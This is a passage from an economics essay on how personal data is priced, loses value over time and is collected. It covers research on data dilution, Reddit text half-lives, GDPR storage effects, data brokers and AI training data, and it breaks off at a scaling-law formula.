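Bergemann and colleagues conclude that giving people legal control over their own data is not enough, because each person would still sell it for very little. They suggest that consumers could bargain as a group, which would have to weigh the harm its members do to each other. Galperti and colleagues also favour such data unions, and show that a union would restore efficiency in their model. Sun instead proposes a form of consent that would let customers veto the use of someone else's record to set the price they are charged. People who would gain from the disclosure could allow it, and the rest could refuse.

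### Selling the same data twice

Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025) argue in *Data sales and data dilution* that a broker that owns the only copy of a useful dataset often can't charge a high price for it, because the broker has to compete with its own future sales.

In one model, two producers compete to sell each good, and data allows a producer to cut its costs. If only one has the data, it can undercut the other and still make a profit. If both have it, competition passes the savings on to customers, and neither makes a profit. The data's value to a producer therefore falls linearly as more producers get it, reaching zero when they all have it. The seller would earn the most by supplying only half of the producers.

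Once a seller has supplied half of the potential buyers, it can always make a little more money by selling another copy. The copy costs nothing to make, and the loss falls on the earlier buyers, who have already paid. Buyers expect this, so they offer less from the start. A contract forbidding further sales would be hard to enforce, since the seller could rename the dataset or add a little noise, and each buyer might wait for another to sue.

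A seller can lose much of its income if it cannot make a believable promise to limit sales. Suppose that producers would pay $100 for a dataset if the seller could promise to supply only half of them, and that both sides value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Without that promise, the formulas give an opening price of $48. The seller supplies 24% of the producers in the first year and 24% of those remaining in each later year, and the price also falls by 24% a year. Over the life of the dataset, the seller earns 48% of what it would have earned with a believable promise.

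The price of personal data can be low from the first sale if buyers expect their competitors to get the same data. Anagnostou and Lambrou expected prices to collapse later, once every company had it.

A subscription solves the seller's problem. Subscribers pay for one period at a time and can see how many others have signed up, so nobody pays in advance for an advantage that may not last. If the seller adds too many subscribers, it has to charge all of them less in that same period. Because the seller now bears this loss itself, it stops adding subscribers at half of the market. But subscriptions cost money to set up and bring in revenue more slowly. Liu and colleagues therefore expect one-off sales mainly from companies short of cash, and for data that has few potential buyers or goes out of date quickly.

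### Evidence from a data marketplace

To test these predictions, Liu and colleagues collected details of 3,206 products from 445 sellers on Datarade, an online marketplace for data. Sellers offered 64% of the products as a one-off purchase and 81% under a monthly or yearly licence. About half of the products were available both ways, 31% only under a licence and 14% only as a one-off purchase.

Sellers mostly differed as predicted. A company that had raised two rounds of venture capital was 6.5 percentage points less likely to offer one-off purchase than a company that had raised one. Products that lost value fastest were 17 percentage points more likely to be available for one-off purchase, in a smaller sample that excluded data with daily updates. Licences were more common when the likely buyers were concentrated in a few industries, which made those buyers more likely to be competitors.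 Data sellers also grew more slowly than other technology start-ups. Between funding rounds, their value rose by about 2.5 times its earlier level, compared with an average of 5.8 times for start-ups in the sample.

Liu and colleagues don't claim that these correlations establish causes. Subscriptions also appeal to customers who want updates, which is a more ordinary explanation. The most direct test would be whether a dataset's price falls as the seller finds more customers, but few products on Datarade show a price. Many of the products are lists of companies and business contacts, so the evidence isn't specifically about consumers.

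The model is less useful for explaining the very lowest prices. It describes a single seller with a unique dataset, but many brokers can supply a person's age, sex and location, and competition between them is enough to explain why those facts cost so little. Dilution is more relevant to data that only one company has.

### Cheap data can be bad data

A seller that expects a low price has less reason to spend money on making its data accurate and complete. In the example above, a seller of one-off copies would add less than half as much quality as a subscription seller with the same data (before counting the cost of setting up the subscriptions). The customers of the producers that buy the data also lose, because better data would have made the producers' goods cheaper. Liu and colleagues conclude that subscriptions are often better for consumers even though they give the data seller more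 market power. The exception is when shoppers switch easily between goods, because data sellers then have little reason to invest in quality under either arrangement.

This is nearly the opposite of the worry about externalities, which is that people share too much. The two claims are compatible because they concern different prices and each model leaves out the cause of the other's result. In the dilution model, nobody minds having their data collected, and in *Too Much Data*, the data already exists and nobody has to spend anything to improve it. Both problems could easily arise at the same location broker, which might pay phone users nothing for records they would rather keep private and then leave errors uncorrected because the records sell for so little.

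The policy advice is harder to reconcile. Liu and colleagues want competition authorities to intervene less in data markets, and they compare protection for data sellers to patents, which reward inventors with a temporary monopoly. A tax on data sales would reduce the income that they think pays for quality.

Oversharing is the bigger problem when collection harms people and their records overlap heavily, as with data that companies use to work out the highest price each group will pay, while undersupply matters more when the data takes effort to produce and its buyers compete with each other. A trading signal loses its value if every investor has it, but a weather forecast is just as useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, however many others have seen it. Much personal data is a by-product of running a website or an app, so a low resale price gives its owner little reason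 to stop recording it, though it may well discourage the owner from checking it.

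## How data loses value with age

Anagnostou and Lambrou expected companies to turn to dynamic data, which goes out of date, but they did not estimate how quickly. A phone's location may be useless to a nearby café within the hour, while a home address can stay accurate for years. Most data falls between the two, and it is hard to guess where, so a group of researchers developed a way to measure the loss of value.

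### Converting old data into current data

In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) express the value of an old dataset as an amount of current data. They train a model on the old data, measure its error on current data, and work out how much current data would have produced a model with the same error. This amount is the old dataset's equivalent size. If 100 megabytes (MB) of text from 2012 is as useful for predicting today's text as 60 MB of today's text, its equivalent size is 60 MB and its effectiveness is 60%.

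The last step requires a learning curve, which shows how a model's error falls as it trains on more current data. The researchers find the old model's error on this curve and read off the amount of current data that produces the same error. The conversion is useful because losing the equivalent of half a dataset is easier to understand than a slightly higher prediction error.

The researchers tried the method on posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit from 2006 to 2018. They trained a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 44.9 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to predict the next word. They divided the text by month, or into longer periods for the site's early years, and trained separate models on samples of 1.25 million to 40 million words. Then they tested the models on text from all the other periods. A model trained on text from 2006 to 2009 made the best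 predictions until January 2010, when one trained on text from 2010 overtook it. After about seven years, 100 MB of text was worth about 50 MB of current text.

The seven-year figure is rough, and elsewhere in the paper it is seven to eight years. Some datasets appeared to be worth more than 100% of their size in August 2017. Valavi and colleagues attribute this partly to the shape of the learning curve. When an old dataset is still nearly as good as new, a tiny error in measuring the model's performance can change the equivalent size by tens of megabytes. Reddit was also growing quickly and attracting people with different interests, so some of the loss may reflect a change in who was posting rather than in how people write in general.

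### Why more old data may not make up for its age

Valavi and colleagues also prove that even an unlimited amount of old data can have a limited equivalent size, meaning that some finite amount of current data would be just as useful. A model trained on endless text from 2012 would learn the language of 2012 perfectly but still make mistakes wherever today's language is different. They contrast this with apples that have dried out in storage. Each gives less juice than a fresh one, but a juice company can always make more juice by using more of them.

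An invented example shows how the limit arises. Suppose a model trained on n MB of current text has an error 1/n above the lowest possible, and using old text adds 0.01 to the error, regardless of the amount. Then n MB of old text is equivalent to n/(1 + 0.01n) MB of current text.

| Old text (MB) | Equivalent size (MB) | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 400 | 80 | 20% |
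| 1,000 | 91 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0% |

This is why Valavi and colleagues object to applying a single discount rate to data, as an accountant might write 10% a year off a van. A fixed percentage of an unlimited amount is still unlimited, but the old text here is never worth more than 100 MB, however much of it there is. The discount has to depend on the dataset's size as well as its age.

The Reddit text followed the same pattern in a much milder form. After eight years, 25 MB of text kept about 55% of its value, 50 MB kept 50%, 100 MB kept 45% and 200 MB kept 40%. Doubling the old text from 100 MB to 200 MB still raised its equivalent size from about 45 MB to 80 MB. The experiment therefore supports the claim that large datasets age faster, but it did not come close to a ceiling on equivalent size. The theorem guarantees only that a ceiling exists. If the language has changed very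 little, the ceiling could be higher than the amount of text any company owns.

Valavi and colleagues go further and argue that adding old data to new can make a model worse. They say a company should delete its oldest data if the rest becomes relevant enough to compensate for the smaller size. Deleting half of a dataset helps only if the remaining half is more than twice as effective per megabyte. They accept that keeping the old data and giving it less weight would be better, but they think the right weights would take a lot of computation to find and would keep changing. The Reddit experiment did not test any of this, because each model trained on text from a single period.

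### History and hockey

The rate at which Reddit text loses value varies enormously by subject around the site-wide average. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) repeated the measurements for individual forums, using 100 MB of text each time, and calculated each dataset's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value.

| Forum | Half-life (years) |
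|---|---|
| History | 168.9 |
| Relationships | 66.7 |
| Technology | 12.8 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| American football (NFL) | 6.9 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 3.7 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 2.8 |

The half-life of 169 years is an extrapolation, since the text covered only 2012 to 2018. It means that text about history lost only about 2% of its value in six years. People on the history forum were discussing events that had finished long ago, while the subject of the world news forum was still changing.

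The researchers suggest that text from sports forums loses value faster when there are more games to discuss. NBA teams played 82 games a season and NFL teams played 16, and text about basketball lost its value nearly twice as fast as text about football. Baseball fits this pattern less well, because its teams played 162 games but the half-life was 5.7 years. The researchers attribute this to baseball players' longer careers. That may be right, but with so few sports it is easy to find an explanation for each one.

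Half-lives also make ageing look smoother than it is. Political text from October 2012 kept most of its value until 2015, then lost a lot of it before the 2016 US presidential election. The value of old hockey text rose and fell with the season. An exponential curve, in which data loses the same percentage every year, fitted the overall trends better than the alternative the researchers tried. That result is compatible with their objection to a single discount rate, because all these datasets were the same size.

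### Stocks and flows

We can use the half-life to estimate how much a company gains by keeping its old data. Suppose a company steadily collects f units of data a year, and all its data loses value at a rate of d a year. Its effective stock, measured in units of fresh data, grows until it levels off at f/d, where the yearly loss equals the yearly inflow. Since d is 0.693 divided by the half-life, this stock is about 1.44 times the data collected in one half-life.

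| Half-life | Effective stock | Share left a year after collection stops | Time for a newcomer with the same inflow to build 90% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | About six weeks' inflow | 0.02% | 3.3 months |
| Three years | 4.3 years' inflow | 79% | 10 years |
| Seven years | 10 years' inflow | 91% | 23 years |

A company whose data has a half-life of one month gains little by stockpiling it, and would soon have almost nothing useful if it stopped collecting. If the half-life were seven years, the company could stop for a year and its data would lose little value. A competitor would need only a few months to catch up when the half-life is one month, but decades when it is seven years. However, the competitor would have to collect new data just as fast, which may require just as many users. Valavi and colleagues warn that a large user base can still help one company dominate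 a market in which old data is nearly worthless.

Economists often model data markets with the same formula. In *Dynamic Pricing for a Two-Sided Data Market Platform*, Bo, Yang and Huang (2026) describe a hypothetical platform whose stock of data shrinks at a constant rate while new purchases add to it. They assume a rate of 0.1 in their numerical examples rather than measuring it.

The formula is only an approximation. It treats the decay rate as constant, whereas the Reddit results imply a half-life of about nine years for 25 MB of text and six years for 200 MB. It also adds up the value of each year's data as if old and new data never interfered with each other. Finally, it assumes a steady inflow, which most technology companies don't have. If inflow grows by 30% a year, a company whose data has a seven-year half-life holds the equivalent of less than three years of its current inflow,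 not ten, because most of the data it has collected is recent.

Even when data loses value quickly, collecting it in bursts can work better than collecting it constantly. In *Buying Data Over Time*, Immorlica, Kash and Lucier (2021) consider someone who has to keep estimating a quantity that drifts, such as a politician tracking what voters think about funding for parks. The politician can take an average of one noisy sample per period, and can also decline to take a position, for a fixed loss of 0.75. Taking one sample every period gives an average loss of 0.618. Taking two samples every other period reduces it to 0.582, because the politician gets a good estimate half of the time and stays silent the rest of the time. Alternating two periods of no samples with two periods of two samples each lowers it slightly further, to 0.576.

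This result depends on having a tolerable fallback and on gradual change. Immorlica and colleagues find that if the world usually stays the same but occasionally changes abruptly, as political discussion seems to have done before the 2016 election, it is better to take a few samples regularly and buy many more once something appears to have changed.

### What happened when search engines kept less

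Some search engines have changed how long they keep records of people's searches, which provides a test outside the laboratory. Under pressure from European data protection authorities, Yahoo cut the period from 13 months to 3 in December 2008, and Microsoft's Bing cut it from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Yahoo extended its period to 18 months in April 2011. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) checked whether search results got worse.

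Chiou and Tucker could not observe the quality of search results directly, so they looked at where people in the UK went after using a search engine. If the results were poor, more people should have searched again, on the same site or another one. The researchers compared traffic from the engine that had changed its policy with traffic from the others, over windows of two, four and six months. None of the three policy changes had a statistically significant effect.

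One possible explanation for the absence of a visible effect is that old searches go out of date quickly. By the stock and flow arithmetic, a company that keeps search records for 3 months instead of 13 loses only about 12% of its effective stock if the records have a half-life of one month, but 76% if the half-life is seven years. Chiou and Tucker similarly suggest that old searches may be of little help with current news. They also cite Google's statement that a fifth of the searches it received each day were ones it had not seen in the previous 90 days.

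But there are other explanations. The search engines mostly promised to make old records anonymous, for example by deleting the internet address attached to each search, rather than to delete them. They may have gone on learning from the words people typed. If so, the study measured the value of linking old searches to a person, and it provides little evidence about the value of the searches themselves.

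The estimates for Yahoo are also imprecise. The average search site in the sample received 0.85% of the clicks leaving a search engine, and the two-month results are compatible with a rise of about 0.2 percentage points after Yahoo's first change. That would be a noticeable deterioration. The estimate for Bing over the same window is much tighter. Google, which had most of the market, did not change its policy, so the study can't show what it would have lost. Yahoo itself said that it went back to 18 months because it needed more data to personalise its services. (Tucker had received funding from Google for other research.)

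### Five years in the national accounts

Statisticians now have to choose a lifespan for data, because the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies, counts data as an asset that companies produce. The 2008 edition let statisticians include the cost of preparing data for a database but not the cost of acquiring it. The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* recommends an average service life of five years when a country has no better information, and encourages countries to use different service lives for different industries if they can.

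If spending on data is steady, the default five-year service life means that about five years' worth of data is in use at any time. The equivalent figure for Reddit text with a seven-year half-life is ten years, about twice as long. The comparison is inexact because a service life measures how long organisations use data, while a half-life measures how quickly the data loses predictive value. The choice of service life still matters, because it usually affects the estimated stock of an asset more than any other assumption.

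The five-year useful life is a convention, and it can be badly wrong for a particular dataset. By default, statisticians treat everything a company spends on producing its own data as investment, even if some of that data is useless within a year. A feed of live locations could be assigned the same five-year life as a list of customers' addresses.

The accounts are also a poor guide to the price collapse that Anagnostou and Lambrou predicted, because statisticians value data that a company produces for its own use by what it cost to make. They estimate the share of time that workers spend producing data (64% for data entry clerks, for example), take that share of their pay and add a mark-up for other costs. A fall in brokers' prices would not directly change this figure.

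Santiago Calderón (2026), an economist at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), presents experimental estimates in *Toward Economics Statistics On*. In these estimates, counting companies' own data and databases as investment raises average US growth between 2002 and 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year. How fast data depreciates is one of the questions still under discussion, according to BEA's *Research Spotlight*.

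### Whether language models age in the same way

Language models' training data goes out of date as language and facts change. Valavi and colleagues point out that "download Windows" would probably have been followed by "XP" in 2002 and "10" in 2020. Older text also lacks names and expressions that have appeared since it was written. A model trained on old medical articles may repeat advice that doctors have since dropped.

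The Reddit experiments measured all of this at once, but their largest training sample had only 40 million words. Pretraining for two of the K2-Horizon models used roughly half a million times as much. If larger datasets always age faster, as the theory predicts, a current model's training data should age faster than Reddit's seven to eight years. But the measurements covered only 25 MB to 200 MB of text, and it would be reckless to extend the trend that far beyond them.

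There are also reasons to expect data to lose value more slowly. Developers train models on text from many different years, so a model can learn how the language changed and infer which period a question concerns. The proof that unlimited old data has limited value does not apply to a model that can do this well. The proof also assumes that the model trains only on text from the past, whereas a developer can add a small amount of recent text to a large old collection.

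How quickly data loses value depends on what people want from the model. The Reddit test measured how well a model predicted the next word, including the names of that season's hockey players. A geometry proof is as useful for teaching mathematics as it was in 1990, while a programming example can stop working when the software it relies on changes. Old training data is also less of a problem when developers give a model access to live content, which some of them pay for, so that it can look up recent events.

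Personal data in particular may stay valuable to an AI developer much longer than to an advertiser. A list of newly engaged couples is worth little to a wedding photographer after a year or two. But a model can still learn from an old post in which someone worries about getting married, because it shows how people write about that worry. At the half-life measured for the relationships forum, the post would still have 90% of its value after ten years. This assumes the developer wants to learn about language, as Anthropic says it does, and not about the couple.

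### Text from before chatbots

Some old text may become more valuable. People wrote most of the text that web archives had saved by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT; the main exceptions were spam, machine translation and other automatic text. A developer who collects a web page today can't be sure that a person wrote it. Researchers have run experiments to test whether training on models' output is harmful. If it is, developers should be willing to pay more for text they know people wrote.

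Equivalent size, as Valavi and colleagues define it, can't show such a premium, because it compares old data with current data and never values an old dataset at more than its full size. A more awkward problem is that the method tests a model on current text. If chatbots wrote much of that text, a model trained on chatbot output will probably predict it better. Old human writing would then score badly because it lacks the chatbot text that the developer wanted to avoid. To detect a premium, researchers would have to test models on something else, such as recent writing that they had watched people produce, or tasks with answers they could check.

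The premium needed for human authorship depends on the subject. If the Reddit half-lives have held since 2015, which is a big assumption, a history discussion from that year would still have about 96% of its value. A 5% premium would make it worth more than the same amount of new text. World news from 2015 would have about 8% of its value left, so developers would prefer it to new text only if they valued human text thirteen times as highly.

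Such a premium would increase the value in use of old text, but not necessarily its resale price. Anyone can download old versions of web pages from Common Crawl, so no company can charge much for another copy. Unpublished archives could sell for more, because a publisher or employer with fifteen years of dated documents may hold the only copy, and nobody can produce more text from before 2022. Buyers would still want evidence that the dates are genuine, since a chatbot can write a letter and date it 2015.

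## Whether a lower price weakens the incentive to collect

The second claim in the chain is that companies will collect less personal data if it becomes cheaper. Whether they will depends on which price falls and what they do with the data.

### The collector's decision

A company can gain from another record by using it, by selling it, or by keeping it in case a use turns up later. It also has to gather the record (and perhaps pay the person for it), store it, and accept the risk of fines or lawsuits if something goes wrong. Collecting the record makes sense if

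value in use + resale revenue + value of possible later uses > cost of gathering + cost of storage + expected liability.

The invented supermarket from the first section gives a household $50 a year in discounts, makes an extra $80 by using the household's data and sells the record for five cents. Suppose that possible later uses are worth $1, that storage and liability cost $5, and that a broker also holds a record of the same household. The broker has no use of its own for the record and pays the household nothing. It sells copies to 40 buyers at five cents each and spends $1 on obtaining the record, storage and liability. The table shows what each company gains per household per year.

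| Change | Supermarket | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| None | $26.05 | $1.00 |
| Resale price falls from 5 cents to 1 cent | $26.01 | −$0.60 |
| Discount falls from $50 to $25 | $51.05 | $1.00 |
| Supermarket's value in use falls from $80 to $40 | −$13.95 | $1.00 |
| Storage and liability cost $1 more | $25.05 | $0.00 |

The lower resale price turns the broker's profit into a loss but costs the supermarket only four cents. A lower compensation price makes collection more attractive, as long as people still agree to it. Only the lower value in use gives the supermarket a reason to stop collecting, and even then it could continue if it cut the discount to less than $36.

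*Valuing Data as an Asset* (Veldkamp, 2023) describes how the grocery chain Whole Foods pays for data with discounts. Customers get 5% to 10% off some products when they scan a code that links their shopping to their Amazon account. If they would scan it for 3% off, the scheme would be more profitable and Whole Foods would have more reason to expand it.

A low resale price can reduce collection in a way that the table leaves out. If brokers sell a person's age and income bracket for a fraction of a cent, a shop might as well buy those facts instead of asking its customers. Fewer companies might then gather static data themselves. But someone still has to collect data to keep the brokers' files up to date, and a shop that delivers still needs its customers' addresses.

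Even brokers seem able to stay in business at very low prices. They were already charging a twentieth of a cent for basic facts in 2013, yet they remained numerous. *The Growing Compliance Pressure Facing Data Brokers* (Tang and Lardner, 2026) reports that Californians had more than 500 separate opt-out systems to navigate before a 2023 law ordered the state to set up a single one. A broker can sell the same file many times at almost no extra cost and charge more for rarer lists.

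### Data as a by-product

Much personal data is a by-product of a company doing something else. A shop records a sale so that it can handle refunds, and a map app has to know where you are to give directions. In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) build this into their theory by assuming that the number of data points a company gets is its output multiplied by a measure of how well it harvests data. Jones and Tonetti (2019) make a similar assumption in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. In their example of self-driving cars, every mile driven produces data that improves later trips.

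If each transaction automatically produces data, gathering it costs almost nothing, and even a small expected benefit justifies recording it. Storage and analysis can still be expensive. Veldkamp distinguishes between the workers who turn raw records into usable datasets and the analysts who then recommend what to do. A company whose data became less valuable could save money by employing fewer of both, and might still record as much data as before.

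The price can still matter because it affects how much business the company does. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that a company may give its product away, or sell it at a loss, if the resulting data is valuable enough. They compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it made a profit. In their model, data also improves the product, which attracts more customers and so generates more data.

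This loop could run backwards. If the data lost its value, the company would have less reason to subsidise its customers. It might start charging for the service, lose some customers and collect less data. In theory, this is the most convincing way that cheap data could reduce collection, and it would matter most for an app whose only income comes from selling its users' data.

A lower price for data matters much less to the largest platforms, because they earn money mainly by using data themselves. Veldkamp notes that Google could sell the names and postcodes of people who bought iPads, but that it more commonly uses what it knows to place advertisements for its clients. A fall in the price of such lists would not make those advertisements less profitable.

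Some companies refuse to sell their data at any realistic price. Jones and Tonetti argue that a company may hoard its data for fear that a competitor would use it to build a better product and take its place. Such a company has no resale revenue to lose when the market price falls. The market price is also a poor guide to what data is worth to its holder because, as Veldkamp points out, firms' valuations of the same dataset can differ by many orders of magnitude.

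### Keeping data in case it becomes useful

A company can delete its records later, but it can't go back and create ones it never made. Some data is therefore worth keeping even if it has no current use, and the more uncertain its future uses are, the stronger the reason to keep it. Today's market price may be a poor guide to this option value, since the eventual buyers may want the data for something nobody is doing yet.

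Photobucket, for example, was the world's leading photo-hosting site in the early 2000s, with 70 million users, and people used it to store pictures for their pages on social networks such as Myspace. By 2024 it had about 2 million users and an archive of 13 billion photos and videos. In April 2024, Reuters' *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data* reported that Photobucket's chief executive, Ted Leonard, was in talks to license the archive to AI developers and had discussed rates of 5 cents to $1 per photo, and more for videos. Even at 5 cents per item, a single licence for the whole archive would bring in $650 million.

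Photobucket had kept the pictures to run a hosting service, long before anyone wanted them for training AI models that generate images. Suppose it costs one cent to store a photo for ten years and the owner might sell a licence for 5 cents. Storage pays for itself if the chance of a sale is above 20%, and that threshold is lower if several developers would each buy a licence. Leonard also told Reuters that licensing could help pay for free accounts, which would bring in more photos.

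But a company may not have the right to use its archive in a new way. In October 2023 Photobucket changed its terms of service to give itself an "unrestricted right" to sell uploaded content for AI training, and former users sued. They allege that Photobucket emailed people who had not used the site for years and treated anyone who did not opt out within 45 days as having agreed, according to the law firm Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*. The court said that merely keeping an account open does not amount to accepting new terms.

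The case is unresolved. Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) reported in March that the judge had sent one user's claims to arbitration, because the terms she originally accepted included a warning that they might change. The judge paused the other claims in the meantime. Mealey's *Image Hosting Service* (2026) reported in February that Photobucket's defence was that it had only negotiated and had not shared any photos for AI. So nearly two years after Leonard described the talks, the company was still denying that it had used the option. Other owners of old archives may conclude that theirs are worth less than the advertised price per photo, but they would probably still keep them.

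### What European companies did when data became costlier to hold

The best evidence on how companies respond to costs comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to secure personal data, document what they do with it, report breaches and answer people's requests to correct or delete their records. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

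Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied the effects using records from one of the largest cloud-computing providers, which show how much data each customer stores and how much computing it does. The figures here come from the paper's February 2026 revision. They compared about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres before the law with about 16,000 that used only American ones, allowing trends to differ by industry and by how heavily firms used the cloud. Storage in the two groups followed similar paths until the law took effect.

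After that they diverged. European firms stored 12.9% less data in the first year than if they had kept pace with the American firms, and 25.7% less in the second. Their use of computing was 7.8% and then 15.4% lower on the same basis. (The researchers treat differences in logarithms as percentages, which slightly exaggerates differences of this size. The exact figure for storage in the second year is about 23%.) European firms may well have stored more data every year, while American firms added to theirs faster.

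Demirer and colleagues then estimated how large a cost increase would explain this behaviour. They treated data and computing as two ingredients that a firm combines, and used changes in cloud prices to estimate how easily it can replace one with the other. They found that it can't do so very easily, which helps explain why computing fell as well. The firms behaved as if the law had made data 22.4% more expensive to hold. Their total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of what they spend.

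The researchers inferred the rise in cost from what firms did, so the figures of 22% and 26% are not independent measurements of a cost and the response to it. The response also varied by industry. Manufacturers faced the smallest estimated rise in cost, 15.3%, but cut storage the most, by 40.4%. Software firms faced an estimated rise of 28.1% and cut storage by 25.3%. Demirer and colleagues suggest that data may be less essential to manufacturers. That would fit the collector's decision, since firms that get little value from a record will be the first to give it up.

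The study does not directly estimate what cheaper data would do. A dollar of extra cost affects a collector's decision as much as a dollar of lost benefit, but the GDPR made every record of personal data more expensive to hold, whereas a lower resale price takes revenue only from firms that sell data. The firms in the study were mostly ordinary software, service and manufacturing businesses, and a lower compensation price would reduce their costs and encourage them to collect more. Part of the GDPR's effect also comes from compulsion, because a firm must delete a record when the customer has the right to have it deleted, however much the record is worth.

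The study also measured storage rather than collection, and a firm can store less without collecting less if it deletes data sooner. It could not distinguish personal data from other data, and it excluded multinational companies, including the big advertising platforms. Still, it shows that firms don't hoard data regardless of the cost. The fall in computing suggests that they gave up data they had been using, rather than just deleting old files.

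### The case for a decline in collection

Someone who expects companies to collect less can make a better case from costs and saturation than from prices alone.

Extra data eventually adds little. Jones and Tonetti cite research by Bajari and colleagues (2018) on Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on a product. By that rule, four years of data give only twice the improvement of one year. Data on more products in the same category barely helped. Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that diminishing returns also dominate in the economy as a whole in the long run, because no forecast can be better than perfect and some events are unpredictable however much data a company has.

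Liability, on the other hand, doesn't shrink as a record gets cheaper. Suppose a broker earns a twentieth of a cent from selling a fact about someone, and a leak would cost it $10 per person (an invented figure). A one-in-20,000 chance of a leak would cancel the revenue from the sale. Companies often escape much of the cost of a breach because it falls on the victims, but regulators do impose fines, including on small businesses. Demirer and colleagues found 1,730 publicly reported GDPR fines totaling more than €3 billion. A quarter were below €2,000, and the largest was Meta's €1.2 billion.

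Since January 2026, California residents have been able to use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their data, through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Brokers have had to process these requests since 1 August, according to the State of California's *Check DROP status* page, and in October CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, confirmed in its *DROP FAQ* (2026) that they were doing so. A broker that fails to comply faces a fine of $200 per request per day, as much as it would earn from selling a 20-cent record a thousand times. If a broker ignored requests from 600,000 people, the fines could in theory reach $120 million a day.

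Tobin's *What the Count Counts* (2026) quotes the agency's figures from 24 November, when more than 600,000 users had signed up, with an average of over 200 deletions each. This implies at least 120 million deleted records. Tobin, who writes for the company Sirveil, notes that the agency did not explain how it counts a deletion and that brokers report the outcome themselves. Their reports may be unreliable. Stanford HAI's *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026) found that most brokers ignored rules on disclosing how many requests they received and made it hard for people to exercise their rights.

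The users are only about 1.5% of California's population. But Tang and Lardner note that the national Do Not Call Registry, which lets Americans refuse sales calls, received 50 million registrations within a few months, so there may be plenty of demand for a simple way to opt out. Other states are considering similar laws.

Tracking people across other companies' services has also become harder. Apple's Safari browser blocks third-party cookies by default, and since 2021 iPhone apps have had to ask permission to track people across other companies' apps and websites. But in 2024 Google abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, the most widely used browser.

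These costs make low prices more dangerous for a broker. A company that earns a few cents from a record can't absorb much extra liability or compliance work, so a low resale price and a strict deletion law together could lead it to hold less data, even if neither would alone. This version of the forecast is plausible for brokers but much less so for companies like the supermarket, which have a wider margin and which DROP doesn't cover when they hold data on their own customers.

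### Why collection may continue anyway

Diminishing returns limit how much data a company wants to hold, but they don't imply that it will stop collecting, because data goes out of date. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, which measures a company's stock of knowledge by the precision of its forecasts, a company with a larger stock loses a larger share of it each period. If we put invented numbers into their formula, a company with a stock of 10 loses 9% per period and needs about one unit of new knowledge to replace the loss, while a company with a stock of 100 loses half and needs 50. A company that has nearly all the data it could want may therefore have to collect faster than one that is just starting.

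Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, find some evidence of this balance. They estimate the value of companies' data from how accurately the companies forecast their own revenue and how much profits rise when forecasts improve. Over the past two decades, the value missing from official statistics has stayed at about 1.5% of GDP, which they attribute to diminishing returns and depreciation. Since GDP has grown, the value in dollars must have grown too. The level is very uncertain. Farboodi and Veldkamp, using a different method, put the missing value at 3% to 6% of American GDP between 2003 and 2018. Neither estimate suggests that data's value in use has collapsed, which is what would discourage companies that use their own data from collecting it.

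Restrictions on brokers and third-party tracking may also move collection elsewhere instead of reducing it. If advertisers shift their spending to platforms that have data on their own users, those platforms have a reason to gather more.

AI developers have become another source of demand for data. Tang and Lardner report that private equity investors are taking more interest in data-collection companies because of the demand for training data. Stanford HAI counted 32 brokers in California's 2026 registry that sell data to developers of generative AI. But this is weak evidence of a new market for household records. *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, includes Moody's and PitchBook among the brokers selling to AI developers, and both are best known for financial and business information. The registry doesn't show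 what the developers bought or whether they trained models on it. Brokers also fill in their own entries, which can be wrong. Seven told EPIC that theirs contained errors about sales to foreign countries.

Advertising in AI assistants especially creates demand for dynamic data. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to help choose which ads to show them on its other services. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. A conversation can reveal far more than a search. Someone who asks how to get a pram up three flights of stairs probably has a new baby and lives in a building without a lift, and may soon buy a baby carrier.

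The assistant has to process the question to answer it, so the information costs the company almost nothing to gather. It can also be valuable both for choosing an ad and for training a model. A low price for lists of new parents would do little to discourage this collection, because an advertiser can't learn from a month-old list what someone needs this afternoon.

A company may not need to keep conversations in order to sell advertising. It could choose an ad based on the current message and then delete the message, so that it collects constantly but stores very little. Keeping earlier chats is worthwhile if they improve the choice of ad, as they might for someone who spends three months planning a move. Advertisers will also want to know whether the ad led to a sale, which requires someone to record what the person did next.

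## What more data is worth to an AI model, and what can replace it

The third claim in the chain is that if companies collect less data, AI developers will have less to train on. How much this would hold developers back depends on how much extra data improves a model, and on whether they can get the same improvement in other ways.

### A formula for the value of data

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Researchers find one by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. They usually measure performance by the loss, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token. A loss of 1.94, for example, means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%.

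The best-known scaling law comes from Google DeepMind, where Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

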